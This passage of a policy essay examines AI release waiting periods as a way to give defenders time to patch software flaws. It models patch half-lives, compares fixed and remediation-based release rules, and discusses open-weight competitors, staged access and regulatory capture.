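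The waits would delay later models, but it is uncertain by how much. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work, so they don't confirm each other. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day experiment hopelessly inadequate.

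Before any of these numbers appeared, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. One reason they wanted the option to buy time was to "develop security measures", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, but they didn't suggest how much time that would take.

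### Adaptation buffers

The proposal most relevant to patching is in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner. The first company to build a model with a certain ability may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching that ability then falls quickly. Toner therefore thinks it is futile to try to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands forever. She calls the time between the first such model and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

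Companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying the wide release of a new ability, for example by keeping the model private for a while. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability more clearly, so that preparation starts sooner. A buffer can therefore begin before any defender has the model, which makes it broader than a head start, or what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window".

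Toner's examples for cybersecurity include preparing infrastructure operators for likely attacks, building new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. Toner also warns that a buffer may be too short if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators find it too hard to change their practices.

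### An illustrative calculation

The delay needed for patching depends on how quickly fixes reach real machines. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that defenders find all the flaws that matter on day 0, after which the maker of each program has to write a patch and each operator has to install it. It uses a half-life of 100 days for writing patches, close to the Zero Day Initiative's median time from report to patch, and 43 days for installing them, Verizon's median for fixing a flaw completely.

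If both stages run at a constant rate, and operators can't start until the patch is out, the share of flaws still open on the average machine after t days is

S(t) = (100 × 2^(−t/100) − 43 × 2^(−t/43)) / 57

The 57 is the difference between the two half-lives. The same formula works for a faster chain, with half-lives of 20 days for the maker and 9 days for the operator. The 20 days is similar to Chrome's median for flaws that AI found, and the 9 days is Qualys's median for closed instances.

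Some machines are never patched. If they make up 8% of the total, as in the mixture model fitted to the Qualys data, the share still unpatched at time t becomes 0.08 + 0.92 × S(t), where S(t) is the share of the other machines not yet patched.

| Length of the wait | Half-lives of 100 and 43 days | With 8% never fixed | Half-lives of 20 and 9 days | With 8% never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
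| 30 days | 96% | 96% | 56% | 60% |
| 60 days | 87% | 88% | 22% | 28% |
| 90 days | 76% | 78% | 8% | 15% |
| 120 days | 65% | 68% | 3% | 11% |
| 240 days | 32% | 37% | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| 365 days | 14% | 21% | Under 0.1% | 8% |

With the slower numbers, a 30-day delay achieves almost nothing, because few makers have finished a patch by then and few operators have installed the patches that exist. A 90-day delay leaves about three quarters of the flaws open, and a 120-day delay still leaves about two thirds open. An open-weight model took roughly 120 days to match Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

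At the faster rates of fixing, a 90-day delay would be enough for nearly everything except the machines that never get a patch. But few software projects have a security team like Chrome's.

### What the formula leaves out

Several omissions make the results too hopeful:

- **Finding the flaws.** If the search itself had a half-life of 60 days (an invented figure), the slow chain would leave 93% of flaws open after 90 days instead of 76%, and 54% after 240 days instead of 32%.
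- **Queues.** The formula lets every maker work on every flaw at once. At the rate they were patching Anthropic's reports in 2026, open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing new.
- **Unfinished repairs.** Most of the half-lives are really medians of completed repairs, so they leave out the slowest cases.
- **New flaws.** Programmers keep adding flaws during the wait, and some patches introduce others.

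The formula is also too pessimistic in some ways. Verizon's 43 days is the time an organisation takes to fix its last affected machine, and most of the machines are safe sooner. Operators can disconnect a machine or filter its traffic while they wait for a patch. Attackers never use most flaws, so 76% is the share of repairs still to be made, not the chance of a break-in. If makers and operators fix the most dangerous flaws first, a delay helps more than the table suggests.

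Pacing also doesn't require fixing everything. It could aim only to leave operators no worse off than they were before the new AI model. In Faghani's model, attackers can exploit a flaw for the time its repair takes minus the time they need to write a reliable exploit. If a repair takes 90 days and an exploit takes 30, the machine is open to attack for 60 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 3 days, the machine is open for 87. Keeping the AI from attackers for the first 27 days would bring that back to 60.

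That is much shorter than any wait needed to finish the repairs, but it works only for flaws that people find at the start of the wait. Once attackers have the tool, they can exploit every flaw found later for the full 87 days.

### Who has the tool during the wait

The calculation counts time from when defenders begin using the new model. If a company finishes a model and lets no one outside use it for 90 days, defenders can't find any more flaws than before, and nearly all the flaws it could have helped them find are still unfixed on the last day.

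The US scheme partly has this problem. Suppose attackers get a model 90 days after it is finished, and only the government has it for the first 30. The trusted partners then have 60 days, and in the slow chain the share of flaws still open is 87% instead of 76%. During those 30 days, the government can search its own systems and share what it finds with others, because the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order doesn't make the length of the wait depend on how many patches have been distributed.

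Amodei's waiting period could have the opposite problem, because defenders and attackers would get the new model at the same time if the developer sold it to the public on the first day. The wait would give defenders more time to repair the flaws that model can find before the next one is released.

A delay can be useful even if defenders don't have the new model. Maintainers could work through the flaws they already know about, and operators could separate their networks or take old equipment offline. But they could have done this earlier, and many didn't.

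### Faster repairs or a longer wait

The formula's result depends only on the ratio of the wait to each half-life, so halving both half-lives has the same effect as doubling the wait. Starting from a 90-day wait in the slow chain, either change cuts the share of flaws still open from 76% to 46%.

Shortening only one of the stages helps less, and how much depends on which one is slower.

| Maker's half-life | Operator's half-life | Still open after 90 days | Wait needed to reach 10% |
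|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 43 days | 76% | About 410 days |
| 100 days | 9 days | 59% | About 350 days |
| 20 days | 43 days | 40% | About 180 days |
| 20 days | 9 days | 8% | About 80 days |

A much faster operator saves only two months if makers still need 100 days to produce half of the patches. For software whose makers already patch quickly, such as browsers, shortening the operator's stage would help more.

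The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* favours resilience over restriction because restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, which may fail, while resilience spreads defences across society. The slow chain provides a more specific reason, since getting from 76% to 8% by waiting alone would take a delay of more than 400 days.

The comparison leaves out how hard each change is. A government can lengthen a waiting period by passing a law, whereas operators' repair half-lives have shown no clear improvement in two decades of measurements. A longer wait may therefore be more realistic in the short run, even though faster repairs would do as much good and also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

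Neither change fixes the machines that never get a patch. If they make up 8% of the total, the wait needed to bring the unpatched share down to 10% in the slow chain rises from about 410 days to about 630, and no wait is long enough to bring it down to 5%. Owners who have done nothing for a year are unlikely to act if an AI company waits another three months.

### Repeated releases

Companies release new models several times a year, so a single delay helps only once. A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, shows what matters in the long run:

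average number of open flaws = flaws found per day × average days from finding to repair

In the slow chain, the average repair takes about 206 days, which is longer than the sum of the half-lives because a few repairs take a very long time. Suppose each new model lets defenders find 1,000 more flaws. If a model arrives every 90 days, about 2,300 flaws will be open on an average day. If one arrives every 180 days, about 1,150 will be open. If models still arrive every 90 days but the half-lives drop to 20 and 9 days, about 460 flaws will be open.

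A single extra 90-day wait, followed by a return to the old pace, would leave the long-run average at 2,300. To help with hardening, pacing therefore has to limit how fast new abilities arrive. The size of each step also matters, because two small improvements could expose fewer flaws than one large one, even if they arrive closer together.

Faghani separates a temporary shock, in which AI works through a large backlog of old flaws, from the new flaws that programmers keep adding. A one-off delay can help with the shock. But if new flaws arrive faster than makers and operators can fix them, repair times keep growing and any fixed gap between models eventually becomes too short.

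In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the rate of AI progress directly. AI companies would report how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the reports, and companies would have to shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. They designed the cap to address loss of control of AI, but it would also slow the arrival of new hacking abilities. Regulators would not have to decide how large an improvement starts a waiting period.

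### A fixed date or a measured condition

The simplest rule is a fixed delay, such as 90 days between giving a model to defenders and releasing it to everyone. Companies can plan for it, and outsiders can easily check whether they followed it. But the right length depends on how fast repairs go, which nobody knows in advance.

A regulator could instead tie the release to how many flaws have been fixed. For example, a developer might have to wait until half of the serious flaws that defenders found with the model were gone from real systems. The slow chain would meet that condition after about 167 days and the fast chain after about 34. This rule would give a developer a good reason to pay for reviewers, patches and help with installing them, because faster fixes would allow an earlier release, which they would not under a calendar rule.

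But everyone who reports the data would then have a reason to make it look better, and the measurements described earlier offer several ways to do that:

- leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, and report the median of the rest
- start the clock when a scan first detects a flaw, instead of when the patch comes out
- mark unresolved findings as accepted risks and remove them from the count
- rate inconvenient flaws as less serious
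- search less thoroughly, so that there are fewer flaws to fix

The last problem is the most damaging, because the rule would penalize the developer whose model helped defenders most. A regulator could reduce these problems by setting the list of flaws at the start, counting unresolved cases, and having someone other than the developer scan for the flaws. Scans from outside a network would still miss machines behind firewalls.

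Making release depend on the measured share of fixed systems could also block a model indefinitely. In the Qualys data, 9% of instances were still unfixed a year after CISA's listing, so a regulator who required 95% to be fixed might wait for years. The developer can't force a hospital to restart its servers or a volunteer maintainer to accept a patch. A company could even delay a competitor's release by patching its own products slowly.

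The dispute about conditional pauses is similar. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that promises to pause if other companies do are hard to keep, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. Lifland is sceptical of blocking models until their developers show enough progress on safety, and prefers limits on computing power. Remediation is easier to measure than safety, but Qualys, Verizon and Tenable disagree about basic repair times, which suggests that much about remediation would still be disputed.

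Combining the two rules would avoid the worst failures of each. The regulator could set a minimum wait of 60 days and a maximum of 180, and allow the release between those limits once owners had fixed an agreed share of the flaws. The maximum prevents an indefinite block, but it also means that the release goes ahead even if repairs have failed. Amodei's version partly follows this approach. It starts with a fixed period that an agency can lengthen, but the agency would do so because of the risks of self-improvement, not because of unpatched machines.

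### Open-weight and foreign developers

Restricting one developer gives defenders extra time only until another developer releases an equally capable model. If an open-weight model matches a restricted model after four months, a rule that keeps the restricted model private for eight months gives defenders at most four months.

Delaying the frontier model itself can leave defenders less time to fix flaws. Suppose an American company could give defenders a new model on 1 January, and a foreign developer will release the weights of an equally good one on 1 May. Defenders would have 120 days before attackers could use the foreign model. If the American company has to wait 90 days before finishing its model and the foreign developer keeps to its schedule, defenders would have 30 days. In the slow chain, this raises the share of flaws still open on 1 May from 65% to 96%.

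The example assumes that the foreign developer doesn't depend on the American one. If the foreign developer copies the American one's methods or learns from its model's answers, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and the buffer may stay the same length. The measured lags don't show whether this would happen, because no frontier company has yet slowed down for long enough to test it.

Supporters of pacing mostly accept that one company or country can't do it alone. Axios says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would lose out by slowing down by itself. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments, and Lifland thinks the US lead over China is far too short for a slowdown of many years without an agreement. Small delays by followers, such as Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM 5.3, also help. In the slow chain, an extra 14 days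 after day 120 lowers the share of open flaws from 65% to 61%.

### Tools withheld from defenders

A rule that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from most defenders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that restricting AI systems impedes their beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as more developers appear. It recommends more effort to reduce the harm from an ability once it has spread. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June but said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default".

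Staged access, the usual reply, does little for organisations that run their own software but are outside the selected group, as in Project Glasswing. The June order directs CISA to make defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but these organisations often lack the staff to act on what a model finds.

Withholding a model matters more when it can build complete exploits, which helps attackers more directly, than when it can write and test patches, which mainly helps defenders. Developers can try to offer patching widely and restrict exploit-building, but the same model usually has both abilities, and finding a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders.

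### Regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, used that phrase for Amodei's November plan. In June, according to O'Brien, Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

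The existing US scheme gives this suspicion some support. The administration finalised its framework for testing models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, since officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries more that officials can reward allies and punish critics if they can secretly choose who counts as a trusted partner.

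A waiting period applies first to whichever company has the strongest model and gives its competitors time to catch up, so it doesn't clearly favour the leader. Audits, licences and approvals are more likely to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The objection that regulation favours established companies is therefore strongest against rules that leave a lot to officials' judgement, and weakest against a short, public waiting period that applies only to models beyond the current frontier. A release condition based on remediation data falls in between. Publishing the data and the formula would leave officials less discretion, but large companies could still afford to fix their flaws sooner and so release sooner.
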